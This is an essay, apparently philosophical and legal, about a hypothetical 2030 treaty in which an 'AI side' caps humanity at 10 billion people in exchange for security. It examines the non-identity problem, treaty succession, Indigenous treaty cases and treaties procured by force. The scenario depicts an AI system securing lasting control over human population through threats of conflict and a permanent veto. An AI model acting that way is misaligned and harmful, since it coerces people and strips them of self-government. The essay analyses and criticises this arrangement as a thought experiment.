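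Large public decisions change when people conceive, because they affect where people work, whom they meet and marry, and which nights couples are at home. The children conceived as a result grow up and have children, so the share of people who owe their existence to the decision keeps growing, "like ripples in a pool". Parfit assumes that after one or two centuries, nobody in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. He asks how many of his readers could claim they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

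He was thinking of policies that slightly raise or lower the standard of living. A choice between a treaty with AI and a war would change who is born much faster, and within a few years of 2030 nearly every baby would be a different person. A woman who is 30 in 2090 was born in 2060, so the official is right about her.

The official then needs to compare her life with the alternative. Suppose her life is worth living, as a secure and wealthy life under the limit surely would be. Parfit leaves open whether causing someone to exist can benefit her, but whether or not it can, the signing was not worse for her. Many people also believe, in Parfit's words, that "what is bad must be bad for someone", which philosophers call the person-affecting intuition. If they are right, the signers did nothing bad to her or to almost anyone born after the first few years.

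The reasoning does not cover children who were already alive at the signing. Parfit imagines someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If the child would have walked through the wood anyway, the person who left the glass has harmed him in the ordinary way, even though the child did not yet exist. A girl born in 2029 can likewise say that a better bargain would have been better for her. But unless people live much longer, everyone who can make this objection will have died by about 2130.

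### A wrong that is worse for nobody

Parfit did not think his argument excused anyone. His example, Depletion, looks a lot like the model agreement. A community uses up its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves people much worse off for many centuries afterwards. Those people would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources, so the choice is worse for none of them, yet most readers still think something is wrong with it.

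Parfit suggested a principle, which he called Q, that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome with the lower quality of life is worse, even if the people are different. Q does not apply to the choice between the limit and no limit, because the numbers would differ. It does apply to the choice between two treaties that both keep the population at 10 billion, where one shares birth permits fairly between old and young and the other lets the old keep all the places. Under Q, the second treaty would be worse, even though the people born under it would owe it their existence.

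Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, argues that it is wrong to make things go much worse if some alternative would be worse for nobody, violate nobody's rights and have no other moral flaw. On this view, if the AI side would have agreed to a review every fifty years, and asking for one would not have burdened the signers, they acted wrongly by leaving it out. David Boonin accepts that such choices can make things go much worse, but denies that an act can be wrong if it is worse for no one. He compares them to not giving a small sum that would save a distant child. But he is troubled by the case of a generation that adopts a risky energy policy for a slightly higher standard of living, when the policy will probably kill tens of thousands of people five hundred years later.

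Parfit's principle gives later humans a reason to think badly of the signers, but it gives the couple no special standing to object, since a visitor from another planet who read the treaty could make the same objection. The couple believe that somebody has wronged them, and showing that requires a different kind of argument.

### The couple who sold their child

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka stressed in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* how heavily the identity of future people depends on the conditions in which their ancestors have children. He also devised the case that tests the official's answer most severely. A wealthy man offers a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over to him at birth as a slave. They sign a binding contract and carry it out. In Kazez's retelling in *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), they want the money for a yacht, the master turns out to be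 fairly enlightened, and the boy grows up with a life he thinks worth living. Without the contract, the couple would have had a different child or none.

Kavka called the couple's act outrageous, and hardly anyone disagrees, even though they did not make the boy worse off than he would otherwise have been. If that fact does not excuse the couple, the same fact cannot by itself excuse signers who create people already bound by a treaty.

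The model agreement is milder than Kavka's contract. The limit takes away only one freedom, the signers would have had children anyway, and, most importantly, they sign to get security instead of a yacht. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a variation in which the parents are slaves who cannot escape, so any child they have would be born a slave. Few people would blame them for having one. Signers who faced certain conquest would be much closer to these parents than to the couple with the yacht. The couple would be the closer comparison if the signers could have had peace on easier terms but wanted a larger share of the universe.

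The slave owner's claim is no stronger in one version than in the other. The enslaved parents may be blameless, but that gives him no right to their child's labour. The AI side likewise could not defend its claim on people born later merely by showing that the signers had no choice.

### Rights, harm and principles

James Woodward argues that Kavka's contract is wrong because it violates the child's rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he compares it to an airline agent refusing to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The refusal violates Smith's right against discrimination, and he can object to it even if the plane crashes, killing everyone aboard, and the refusal saved his life. In the same way, the slave child has a right not to be born a slave or made one, and his parents violated it even though his life is good on the whole.

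The couple in 2090 would have to say which right the signers violated. A right to have a child at all is open to dispute when places are limited. The couple could more easily defend a right to take part in setting the limit, since adults normally have a say in the rules they live under and the veto removes most of that say.

Parfit replied that someone who is glad to be alive, and who could not have lived without the violation, may in effect have waived her right, as surgeons presume an unconscious patient would waive hers. J. David Velleman answers that being glad to have been born does not waive any right. *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (2015) describes a related view, on which people have claims against one another that are not only about how well off anyone ends up. On this view, the signers would wrong their descendants if they foresaw the burden and discounted the claims of those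 who would carry it, even if they did not want to impose it.

Parfit's later objection is harder to answer. He imagines two women, Sarah and Clare, who each knowingly conceive a child with a disease that has no effect until it kills at forty. Any child of Sarah's would have the disease, while Clare could have waited two months and had a child who would live to eighty. Most people think that only Clare acted wrongly. But both women treated their children in the same way, so Parfit concludes that Clare's wrong cannot lie in anything she did to her child. Similarly, one generation might sign a permanent limit because it can get nothing better, while another signs the same text although the AI side would have accepted a review. If only the second generation did wrong, Parfit's reasoning implies that the wrong cannot lie in what it did to its successors.

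One might object that whether an act wrongs someone can depend on the alternatives. For example, a surgeon who amputates a leg wrongs the patient if he could have saved it, but not if he couldn't. Parfit could answer that the wronged patient would otherwise have kept his leg, whereas the people born under a permanent limit would not have existed under one open to review. So the rights reply works best where the treatment would be wrong whatever the alternatives were, as slavery is. It is less clear that a population limit is wrong in that way.

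Hallie Liberto asks whether people alive now exploit future people by treating them unfairly. Her approach suits a treaty under which the signers enjoy the security and later people bear most of the burden, but it is harder to call the later people exploited if they turn out far richer than the signers.

Seana Shiffrin argues that an act can harm people without leaving them worse off than they would have been. If a gold bar falls from the sky as a present and hits you on the head, she says, it harms you even if you are better off overall. She also thinks it matters whether someone imposes a harm to prevent a greater one or only to confer a benefit. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to pull him from a fire, but not to make him rich. The signers will say that they were rescuing people from a war. That may be true of themselves and their living children, but people conceived later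 would not have existed without the limit. On Shiffrin's view, the signers gave those people a good life but also harmed them, without their consent.

It is hard to say what counts as a harm if a harm need not make anyone worse off. Elizabeth Harman lists conditions such as pain, discomfort, disease and disability. A couple's grief at being refused a child might count as mental discomfort, but so might many ordinary disappointments. Other philosophers say people are harmed only if their lives fall below some normal or decent level. The couple in 2090 may be healthy, safe and enormously rich, in which case they have not been harmed on this view.

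Rahul Kumar sets aside the question of harm and builds on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Under this theory, people must be able to justify their conduct to each person it affects. *Navigating Nonidentity* explains that Kumar tests a principle by whether a type of person, described in general terms, could reject it. An act can then wrong people as members of that type, whoever they turn out to be. For example, a landlord owes safe wiring to the tenant of a flat before anyone knows who the tenant will be.

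The signers would have to justify the limit to someone born under it who wants a child and has no vote that could change the rule. She could reasonably reject a principle that lets signers give up the right of review in exchange for nothing. She would find it harder to reject one that lets them accept a permanent limit when the only alternative is losing a war, because the people who would die in the war have a stronger objection to refusing the limit. This reply is the most useful of the three for judging the treaty because it distinguishes a needless clause from a necessary one.

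But reasoning about general principles may not give the couple a complaint of their own. *Contractualism, Person-Affecting Wrongness and the Non-identity Problem* (2018) accepts that such reasoning gets around the problem of identity, but argues that it shows only that the act was impersonally wrong, as Parfit's Q does. The landlord example doesn't settle the matter, because a tenant who gets an electric shock would have existed without the faulty flat and could have lived in a better one.

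### Objecting to the permit office

All these replies are about objections to the signing, but the couple in 2090 object to an official's refusal to give them a permit. That refusal may change who lives in the next century, but the couple will be alive whichever way the official decides, so by Parfit's own method of comparison the refusal can be worse for them in the ordinary sense. The non-identity problem arises only when the act someone objects to helped bring that person into existence, and no decision made in 2090 did that for the couple.

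A woman whose parents met in a prison camp owes her existence to the camp, and may find it strange to wish that it had never opened. But there is nothing strange about her objecting if the guards still won't let her out. They can't reply that she wouldn't exist without the camp, because letting her out now would not undo her existence.

The couple lose the ability to seek redress for the signing itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar dispute about reparations for slavery and the Holocaust, in which some philosophers doubt that later descendants can claim compensation for a wrong without which they would not exist. The couple would face the same doubt if they sued the signers' estates for making their lives worse through the treaty. They wouldn't face it if they asked for a permit or asked the AI side to agree to a higher limit.

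The waiver argument also fails here. Perhaps a person who is glad to be alive waives any objection to whatever had to happen for her to exist, but her existence did not depend on the refusal of a permit thirty years after her birth. Sarah's case does not help the official either, because nobody is keeping her child's disease going, whereas people maintain a population limit by refusing permits and refusing to change the number.

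None of this shows that the official should say yes. The couple are alive whether or not the limit is enforced, so the question is how their lives and everyone else's would go in each case. If lifting the limit would start a war, keeping it would be better even for them. If the danger has passed, keeping it is simply a loss to them, and the fact that they exist because of the limit doesn't make up for that loss. The dead-hand objection still applies for a different reason. Jefferson's complaint was about who had the right to decide, and people can lack the right to make a decision for someone even when it doesn't harm that person.

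Suppose the signers had built machines that would enforce the limit for ever and that neither humans nor the AI side could stop. Nobody in 2090 would then be refusing to change the limit, so the couple could object only to the decisions of 2030, without which they would not exist. Oddly, the signers would have made themselves harder to reproach by leaving their descendants less power. That seems a good reason not to accept "you would not have been born" as a defence of permanence.

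### The people who are never born

The limit keeps up to 300 million people from existing. Whether that matters depends on how one values populations of different sizes, and the main views differ greatly.

The narrowest person-affecting view, like Narveson's slogan about making people happy, does not count it as a loss when people are never born. Parfit tests this view with a case in which everyone can choose to live for a thousand years but become unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. The narrow view implies that this is no worse than history continuing, so Parfit thinks the view is "deeply mistaken". Someone who holds it cannot object on behalf of the unborn to a limit of 10 billion, or even to one of ten thousand. She can still count the disappointment of a couple who wanted a child, because the couple exists.

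Average utilitarians divide the total utilitarian's sum of well-being by the number of people. A small invented model shows how far apart this puts the two views. Suppose the human share of resources could support 10 quadrillion people (10^16) at the point where life is only just worth living. Let x be each person's share as a multiple of that bare minimum, and let her well-being be the natural logarithm of x, so that it is zero at the minimum and rises by one each time her share grows about 2.7 times. The number of people is then 10^16 / x, and total well-being is

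10^16 × ln(x) / x.

With 10 billion people, x is a million and each person's well-being is 13.8. Total well-being is highest when x is about 2.7, which means 3.7 quadrillion people with a well-being of 1 each. That total is some 27,000 times the total with 10 billion people.

| View | Best population in the model | Well-being of each person |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3.7 quadrillion | 1 |
| Critical-level, with the level set at 5 | 25 trillion | 6 |
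| Average | As few people as possible | Above 13.8 |
| Narrow person-affecting | None is better, if nobody who exists loses | Any |

The total utilitarian therefore regards the limit as a vast loss, but this is because she prefers a huge population of people whose lives are barely good. Parfit called this kind of conclusion repugnant. Critical-level utilitarians try to avoid it by counting an extra life as an improvement only if it is better than some set level. They would still want 2,500 times as many people as the limit allows. Their view can also rank a few lives not worth living above a larger number of mediocre but good ones.

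An average utilitarian would welcome the limit and ask for a lower one. But her view implies that it is wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else is even happier, which few people can accept. The view becomes harder to accept if digital minds count. If they were happier than humans, every human birth would lower the average, and the best human population might be zero.

Under Parfit's last proposal, one outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater sum of benefits, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. He counts being given a good life as a benefit, so the absence of the 300 million missing people is a loss, to be weighed against the slightly smaller shares everyone would have had if those people had existed. He did not say how to weigh the two, so we cannot use the principle to set a specific population limit.

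If the model agreement works as written, digital lives don't change the total utilitarian's verdict, because the resources the missing person would have used go to other humans rather than to machines.

Digital minds would make a difference if a smaller human population left more resources for them, either because humans gave up what they did not use or because a larger population would have fought for a share above 0.01%. On Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical figures, the energy that keeps one human alive could sustain 120 digital minds. The resources that another 300 million people would have used could then support 36 billion digital minds. If the digital minds had lives as good as human lives, the limit would greatly increase total well-being. If they felt nothing, the well-being that the 300 million people would have had would be lost. A total utilitarian unsure which is true would favour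 the limit if she thought the chance that digital minds had lives as good as ours was above 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. By the same reasoning, she would prefer nine billion humans to ten billion, and none to nine billion.

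## Do treaties bind the states and peoples that come after the signatories?

Ordinary treaty law binds later generations without their consent. In the 1817 Rush–Bagot agreement, the United States and Britain each agreed to keep no more than four small warships on the Great Lakes and Lake Champlain. The agreement is still in force, although everyone alive at the time is dead and Canada has taken over Britain's side. Like the model agreement, it sets a numerical limit to keep the peace. But either side can leave on six months' notice, and the two governments have relaxed the agreement more than once by mutual consent.

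### A state outlives its people

Lawyers explain why treaties bind later generations by treating the state, not its inhabitants, as the party to the treaty. A state remains the same legal person when its government falls, when it adopts a new constitution, and when later generations have replaced its whole population. In 1918 the Bolsheviks repudiated the tsars' foreign loans, on grounds somewhat like Jefferson's argument that one generation cannot bind the next to its debts. The lenders' governments never accepted this, and in the 1990s Russia agreed to pay France $400 million to settle the matter. Most of those loans were contracts with private investors, not treaties, but the same principle applies to both.

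Treaties survive a change of government for good reasons. If they lapsed whenever a government fell, a state could escape its promises by staging a revolution, and no other state would offer it lasting terms. Later generations also benefit, because other states must keep the promises they made to earlier generations. A small country whose neighbour recognised its independence a century ago would not want that recognition to expire.

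However, the rule identifies who owes the obligation without explaining why people born later should honour it. It also binds the state rather than the couple in 2090, who are not parties to the treaty. The limit would apply to them as a law of their own country, and any duty to obey it would depend on consent, fair play or whatever else gives a country authority over its citizens.

Humanity is not a state, so each government would probably have to sign for its own people. The rule would then bind each country for any number of generations, but only while the country existed. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia disappeared in the early 1990s. An agreement with no end date would outlast many of its signatories, so it matters what happens to a treaty when one state replaces another.

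### When one state replaces another

Lawyers call this replacement a succession of states. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (1978) covers several kinds of succession, and its rule for former colonies differs sharply from its rule for countries that break up.

Under the clean-slate rule in article 16, a newly independent state does not have to keep a treaty merely because the treaty applied to its territory before independence. The convention defines a newly independent state as one whose territory was previously a dependent territory, with another state responsible for its foreign relations. Such a state can usually join a treaty among many countries by sending a notice. A treaty between two parties continues only if the new state and the other party both agree, expressly or through their conduct, so the other party is not automatically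 bound either.

Article 34 does nearly the opposite. When part of a state separates, or the whole state dissolves, treaties that covered the entire territory continue to bind each new state. This rule does not apply if the states concerned agree otherwise, or if applying the treaty to the new state would defeat the treaty's purpose or radically change the conditions for its operation.

In both cases, under Articles 11 and 12, a succession does not in itself affect a boundary that a treaty established, or rights and obligations that attach to a particular territory and concern its use. So a former colony starts without its ruler's alliances and trade agreements but has to keep the borders its ruler agreed by treaty.

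Signers of the model agreement might try to settle the matter by adding a clause that counts every later government and generation as a party. Under Article 10, a clause making a successor state a party takes effect only when that state accepts in writing. Article 34 might still bind a successor that had not accepted, but it would do so with or without the clause.

The convention has attracted little support. It came into force only in 1996, and the United Nations' official record, *Convention de Vienne sur la succession d'États en matière de traités*, lists 23 parties and another 14 states that signed without ratifying. Overheid.nl's *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the same 23 parties. They include none of the five permanent members of the Security Council and none of the main former colonial powers.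 Eleven of the 23 emerged, or re-emerged, from the break-up of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia.

For everyone else, the question is whether a rule also belongs to customary law, the unwritten law that states make by generally following a practice because they believe it is legally required. In the leading decision, the 1997 *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)*, the International Court of Justice held that article 12 reflects custom and declined to decide whether article 34 does. Judges of the same court had already said in 1986, in a case between Burkina Faso and Mali, that a general rule obliges new states to respect existing frontiers. Lawyers widely accept the clean-slate rule for former colonies, though the court has given it less attention.

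| Rule | Is it custom? | Effect on the model agreement, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| A state survives changes of government and population | Yes | The limit and the guarantee of security both continue |
| Clean slate for former colonies (article 16) | Widely accepted | Both lapse unless the two sides renew them |
| Continuity when a state breaks up (article 34) | Disputed | Both continue |
| Boundaries survive (article 11) | Yes | The division of resources probably continues |
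| Territorial regimes survive (article 12) | Yes | The limit continues only if it attaches to a territory |

The convention covers only written treaties between states, so these effects would apply to an agreement with AI only by analogy. The UN's International Law Commission prepared the text, and its *Draft articles on succession of states in respect of treaties with commentaries* (1974) allows that the same principles might apply in some measure to treaties with other parties, though the commission was thinking mainly of international organisations. Machines that could make treaties would be a much stranger kind of party, and a court would have no precedent for them.

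### The dams on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both under communist rule, agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube for electricity, flood control and better navigation. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and then abandoned it, citing risks to the environment and to Budapest's water supply. Czechoslovakia prepared an alternative scheme entirely on its own territory. Hungary gave six days' notice that it was terminating the treaty, and in October 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted the river. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist on 31 December 1992.

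Hungary argued that even if its notice had not ended the treaty, "the disappearance of one of the parties" had. It said that international law had no rule of automatic succession to treaties between two states, and that it had never agreed to accept Slovakia in Czechoslovakia's place. It described the treaty as a joint investment. Slovakia admitted that the two countries had made no agreement about succession. It relied on article 34, which it considered customary law, and on article 12, because the treaty concerned a particular stretch of river.

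The court accepted the argument from article 12, by twelve votes to three. The judges agreed that the treaty was a joint investment, but they pointed out that its main elements were a large, indivisible complex of structures on specific parts of both countries and new shipping rules that affected other users of the Danube. They concluded that the treaty had created a territorial regime and had therefore bound Slovakia from its first day of independence. Article 12 preserves territorial rights and obligations without mentioning the treaty that created them, which supported Hungary's case. But the judges thought the drafters had chosen that wording because many boundaries outlast the treaties that drew them, so it did not mean that a treaty still in force would lapse.

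The judgment is a weaker precedent than it looks for binding people who object, because Slovakia, the new state, wanted the treaty to continue, while Hungary, which had signed it, wanted to be released. The Slovak government had also supported the project while Slovakia was still part of Czechoslovakia. The judges noted this, though their decision did not depend on it. Later generations under a population limit would have had no such role in the agreement.

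Hungary's position is closer to that of later generations bound by a population limit. The government that gave notice in 1992 was freely elected, and it had inherited the 1977 treaty from a one-party state that never allowed Hungarians a free vote on it. The court still held that the treaty bound Hungary. Unlike those later generations, though, most adults in Hungary in 1992 had been alive when the treaty was signed, and the river works did not restrict how many children they could have.

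The court's requirements for the two countries were more flexible than the text of their 1977 treaty. According to the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), a press release issued with the judgment, both had broken their obligations and had to negotiate in good faith "in the light of the prevailing situation". Hungary did not have to build the dam at Nagymaros, because both sides had given up the method of generating power that made it useful. The judges wrote that the treaty's purpose and the parties' intentions should prevail over its literal application, and that modern environmental standards should guide how the two states carried it out.

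If the limit is meant to keep the division of resources from being reopened, a reasonable judge reading the model agreement in the same spirit might excuse 10.1 billion people who are content with 0.01%. They would do little harm to that purpose, whereas nine billion people demanding 1% would threaten it badly. But the Danube treaty included general duties to protect nature and water quality, which the judges could read in the light of new knowledge. The model agreement gives a single number, and it is hard to interpret "10 billion" as anything else. The two governments had also asked the court to decide, whereas the parties to the model agreement have not provided for a judge.

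### A continuing state or a former colony?

An official defending the limit would compare later humans to the citizens of a continuing state, because they live in the same countries, vote in the same parliaments and inherit the same treaties. A couple challenging the limit might instead compare themselves to the people of a former colony, for whom a foreign government signed treaties without asking them.

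The clean-slate rule is usually justified on the ground that a ruler who does not represent a people should not be able to bind them once they can speak for themselves. The preamble to the 1978 Convention refers to the equal rights and self-determination of peoples. This justification suits the couple quite well, because people born after 2030 had no representative when the signers accepted the limit, and they bear most of its burden.

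The clean-slate rule would release a colony even from a treaty that a conscientious governor had negotiated with great care, so the signers' good intentions would not be enough to defeat the couple's claim. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the signers. The colonial power chose not to consult its subjects, while the signers had no way to consult people who did not yet exist. Most parents also care more about their grandchildren than colonial governments cared about their subjects.

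A more serious difference is that a colony becomes independent on a particular day, and from then on it has a government that can decide which treaties to keep. Generations overlap, as Hume pointed out, so no such day arrives for people born after 2030, and a fixed total could not survive if each of them were free to refuse it at 21. I think this explains why the law treats generations as parts of one continuing state. The overlap does mean that people need a settled occasion to reconsider, but the parties could provide one by agreeing on a date, so it doesn't justify never having one.

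The analogy with a continuing state fails at a different point, the powers that later generations inherit. Citizens who inherit a treaty also inherit all the powers of the government that signed it. They can renegotiate, use whatever exit the treaty allows, or break it and pay compensation. That makes it much easier to accept that their grandparents' signature binds them. People in 2090 would inherit every human institution, but they could not decide how many humans there should be without the AI side's agreement. Their position would resemble that of a colony allowed to run its own schools and roads while its ruler kept control of one subject.

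So later humans may be bound by the signature but not by the veto. They can accept that they are the same party as the signers and have inherited the signers' treaties, and still object that the signers left them less authority on this one subject than an independent people has.

Claiming a clean slate could be dangerous for people in 2090. If the limit no longer bound humans, the guarantee would no longer bind the AI side, just as neither a former colony nor the other party has to continue an ordinary two-party treaty. Many former colonies chose to keep the treaties they had inherited, and people in 2090 might do the same immediately if they still needed protection. The renewed agreement would then be their own, unless the AI side had obtained it by threats. Whether such an agreement would be valid is a separate question, which the 1978 Convention leaves open. A weak party gains from a clean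 slate only if it can manage for a time without an agreement.

New countries would complicate the limit even if nobody compared generations to colonies. Suppose a settlement on Mars broke away from the country that founded it. If lawyers classed it as a former dependent territory, article 16 would release it from the limit. If they classed it as a separated part of the parent state, article 34 would keep it bound. Critics have long complained that the convention treats these cases differently. Under a limit on the total, the classification would affect everyone else. If the Martians were free to multiply but still counted towards the 10 billion, people on Earth would have to keep their own numbers lower. If they did not count, the limit would no longer cover all living humans.

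### Does the limit run with the land?

The AI side might avoid the question of who succeeds whom by arguing that the population limit is like a boundary, which binds whoever lives on either side of it. A Chilean born this year did not agree to the border with Argentina but is still bound by it.

Restrictions on the use of land can also bind later states. In 1856, after the Crimean War, Russia promised Britain and France that it would not fortify the Åland Islands, in the Baltic Sea. Finland later became independent of Russia and claimed the islands, and in 1920 a committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that the restriction still applied. This is probably the best precedent for the AI side, because a powerful neighbour's fears had led to a permanent restriction for the sake of peace, and it bound a new state that had promised nothing.

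But the Åland restriction applied only to the islands. Finland could build as many forts as it liked on the mainland, and a soldier who left Åland was free of the rule. A limit on the number of living humans is not tied to any territory. It would still bind people if they moved to the Moon or exchanged every acre of the human share for something else. In property law, the buyer of a house may have to respect a previous owner's promise never to add a third storey, because that promise concerns the house, but not the previous owner's promise to have no more than two children. The population limit seems much more like the second promise, which lawyers would call personal.

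The other half of the bargain is a better candidate for survival. A clause that assigns certain resources to humans and the rest to digital minds draws a boundary in all but name. Each side may do as it likes within its own portion, and both have reason to want the line to stay where it is, however often their populations turn over. If the law of boundaries offered any guidance, it would favour keeping the division of resources and letting the cap on human numbers fall away. (Even the division is open to some doubt, because the 1978 Convention preserves the principle that every people has permanent sovereignty over its natural wealth. That principle may matter little for distant galaxies, but it would matter for anything humans already used in 2030.)

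The AI side could redraft the limit as a territorial one, for example that no more than 10 billion humans may live in the human region. That might bring it within the wording of article 12, which covers restrictions on the use of territory. But the article makes an exception for foreign military bases, so it does not itself require a successor state to keep a base that its predecessor accepted. Bases are attached to land too, so that cannot be the only thing that counts. Presumably some burdens interfere too deeply with a people's independence to pass automatically to its successors. A foreign power's say over how many children people may have surely interferes at least as deeply as a foreign military base does.

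People also tolerate inherited borders because a border leaves those on each side free to govern themselves, and usually helps them do so by settling where their authority ends. This reason does not apply to the population limit, which takes a subject out of people's authority altogether.

### Four dollars a year

Peoples that are not states also make lasting treaties. In 1850 the Anishinaabe, Indigenous nations of Lake Huron and Lake Superior, signed the two Robinson Treaties with the British Crown, which then governed Canada. The terms were meant to outlive the signers, and later Anishinaabe have relied on them as members of the same nations. This may be the closest real case to the model agreement, because one party was much stronger, the weaker one gave up something enormous, and the terms had no end date.

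The Anishinaabe ceded their territories but kept reserve lands and the right to hunt and fish. The Crown promised them a perpetual annuity of £600 for the Lake Huron nations and £500 for those of Lake Superior, or about $1.70 and $1.60 a person at the time. Unlike most such treaties, these provided that the annuity would rise if the ceded land produced enough for the Crown to pay more without a loss. But the amount for each individual was not to exceed £1, or about $4, unless the monarch was "graciously pleased" to order more.

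The Crown raised the annuity to $4 a person in 1875 and has not raised it since. If prices had risen by only 2% a year, $4 in 2024 would have bought what 21 cents bought in 1875. The effect of the model agreement's limit of 10 billion could also change while the number stayed the same, since it would allow far fewer births a year if people lived much longer.

The Lake Superior nations sued in 2001 and the Lake Huron nations in 2014. The trial judge held that the treaties entitled them to a fair share of the Crown's net revenues from the land. An appeal court rejected the fair share but accepted that the Crown had to raise the payments when its finances allowed. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada, neither Canada nor Ontario denied that it had long been breaking the promise to raise them.

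In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously called the $4 a "soft cap". Up to that amount, the Crown had to raise the annuity when it could do so without loss. Above it, the Crown could choose whether to raise the annuity, but it had to consider doing so from time to time, and courts could review whether it acted honourably. Because the breach was "longstanding and egregious", the Crown also had to increase the annuities for past years. The Lake Huron nations had already settled their claim for past breaches, and the court ordered the Crown to negotiate with the Lake Superior nations within a fixed time.

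Nobody in the case argued that the treaties had lapsed because their signers were dead. The descendants of the weaker party wanted to enforce the old terms, and could do so because those terms were permanent. This supports the view that later humans might be glad of an agreement that neither side could end alone. If the AI side neglected its guarantee for a century and a half, people would want the promise to still be in force.

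The case also shows that a clause allowing change may achieve very little if the stronger party decides whether to use it. The Anishinaabe had negotiated a clause that let their share grow, yet the payment stayed frozen for 149 years. The legal scholar Nigel Bankes quotes Justice Jamal's conclusion that the Crown had "lost the moral authority to simply say 'trust us'". The model agreement has no clause for growth and would leave later humans in a worse position than the Anishinaabe, because the AI side could veto any increase without even having to consider it.

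A better draft could borrow from the Robinson Treaties and let the limit rise whenever the AI side could allow it without loss, at intervals that someone else could check. The AI side might find this hard to refuse, since it would give up nothing it needs. If extra humans took nothing from it because they would all live within the same 0.01%, the limit would rise fairly quickly, but it would stay where it was if the AI side could show that they would threaten its security.

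The later members of the stronger party were bound as well. The Supreme Court of Canada has said that historic treaties bind all Canadians, including the great majority whose ancestors did not sign them. This seems fair because Canada still has the land. The same argument could bind digital minds created long after 2030 to the guarantee of human security, if they were still using the resources that humans had left to them. The argument is harder to apply to the couple in 2090, because security is valuable only while there is a danger, whereas land remains useful to its holders after the signers die.

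The analogy with the Robinson Treaties fails in several places. The Anishinaabe ceded land but did not promise to limit their numbers, so their descendants have never needed the Crown's permission to have children. The leaders who signed in 1850 represented existing nations and had duties to their own people, whereas no body in 2030 could sign for all of humanity. The judges could treat the $4 as a soft cap because of the words about the monarch's pleasure. They resolve doubts about old treaties in favour of the Indigenous party, but they cannot rewrite a clear term such as "never more than 10 billion."

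Most importantly, the Crown accepts the authority of Canadian courts. It fought the case for 23 years and was then bound by the result. The model agreement has no court that the AI side would have to obey. If the AI side promised to review the limit periodically and never did, people in 2179, who would have waited as long as the Anishinaabe had, might have nowhere to bring their claim.

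## When may a later generation leave or reopen the agreement?

Even if the couple in 2090 accepted the official's arguments about succession and fair play, they could still raise two objections. They could say the AI side obtained the signature by force, so the agreement was never valid. Or they could say the world has changed so much since 2030 that the signers' promise no longer applies.

### Promises made from fear

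Thomas Hobbes would have rejected the argument about force. In *Leviathan* (1651) he writes that fear and freedom are compatible, since a man who throws his goods overboard for fear that the ship will sink does so willingly. He holds that a promise made from fear is binding when no common power rules over the parties, which he thought was true of states. A captive who promises a ransom must pay it, because he received his life in return, and a weak prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one must keep it.

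But Hobbes lets the weak prince restart the war if a new and just cause of fear arises, and each party judges for itself whether its fears are just. His account would therefore give little assurance to an AI side that wanted a lasting agreement, because humans frightened into the limit could leave it as soon as something else frightened them.

International law long upheld the peace treaties that victors imposed. Once states had outlawed aggressive war in the twentieth century, it made little sense to keep enforcing the gains from such wars. Article 52 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which came into force in 1980, makes a treaty void if someone procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. While the International Law Commission was drafting the convention, one member said that treaties concluded "at pistol point"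 could no longer stand, according to the United Nations' *826th Meeting* (1966), a record of the commission's debates.

Bothe (1967) explains the connection in *Comments on Arts. 49 and 70 of the ILC's 1966 Draft Articles*. He says that in any developed legal system only the community, not its individual members, may use force. Hobbes would have agreed about life inside a state, where he thought the civil law could release someone from a promise to a thief. He disagrees with the modern rule only about whether states live under such a law.

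It is unclear whether any law would bind both humans and the AI side. The AI side is not a state and has not signed the UN Charter. In its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the International Law Commission says that the Charter's principles on force apply universally, and it worded the rule to reach beyond UN members. A lawyer for later humans would want to extend the rule to machines. If the AI side replied that no law stood over both parties, it could no longer appeal to the law that obliges parties to keep treaties, and would have to rely on Hobbes's account of agreements made without a common power.

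Some jurists told the commission that Article 52 would be ineffective, because a threat strong enough to make a state sign will usually also make it comply. The commission answered that the United Nations could give the rule some effect. The objection is stronger for a population agreement with AI, because no such body could restrain the AI side. Article 52 would matter mainly after the threat had faded, when people who wanted a larger population would ask whether they were breaking their word.

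### A threat, a warning or a refusal

"Accept the limit or face conflict" could describe several different offers. If the AI side announced that it would attack unless humans signed, that would be the kind of threat article 52 addresses, however generous the terms.

The AI side might instead say that it had no wish to attack anybody, but that it expected a growing human population to try to seize more than 0.01% one day and would defend itself if that happened. The Charter permits self-defence, and warning that you would defend what you already hold isn't extortion. The AI side could fairly call its statement a warning if the resources were distant stars that nobody had reached in 2030. But if they included farmland and power stations that humans were already using, the AI side would have to conquer them before it could defend them, and its statement would be a threat.

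Both sides might also make peace because they fear a war that neither has threatened. Article 52 would not void that agreement, and it shouldn't, because otherwise two frightened enemies could never make a binding peace.

The answer changes most if the AI side only declines to share. Some members of the International Law Commission wanted the rule voiding treaties obtained by force to cover other kinds of pressure, such as a threat to strangle a country's economy. The commission limited the rule to force and left its exact scope to later practice. An AI side that told humans to accept the limit or do without the 0.01% would therefore probably get a valid treaty. That seems right if the AI side had found or made the wealth itself, since it would owe nobody a gift, but wrong if machines already ran the farms and the electricity grid, because a refusal to share could then kill as many people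 as a war.

If humans attacked first and lost, a population limit imposed on them afterwards might be valid despite article 52, because the Vienna Convention leaves open what obligations an aggressor may have to accept. The couple in 2090 could still say that they had attacked nobody.

### Can time cure a forced signature?

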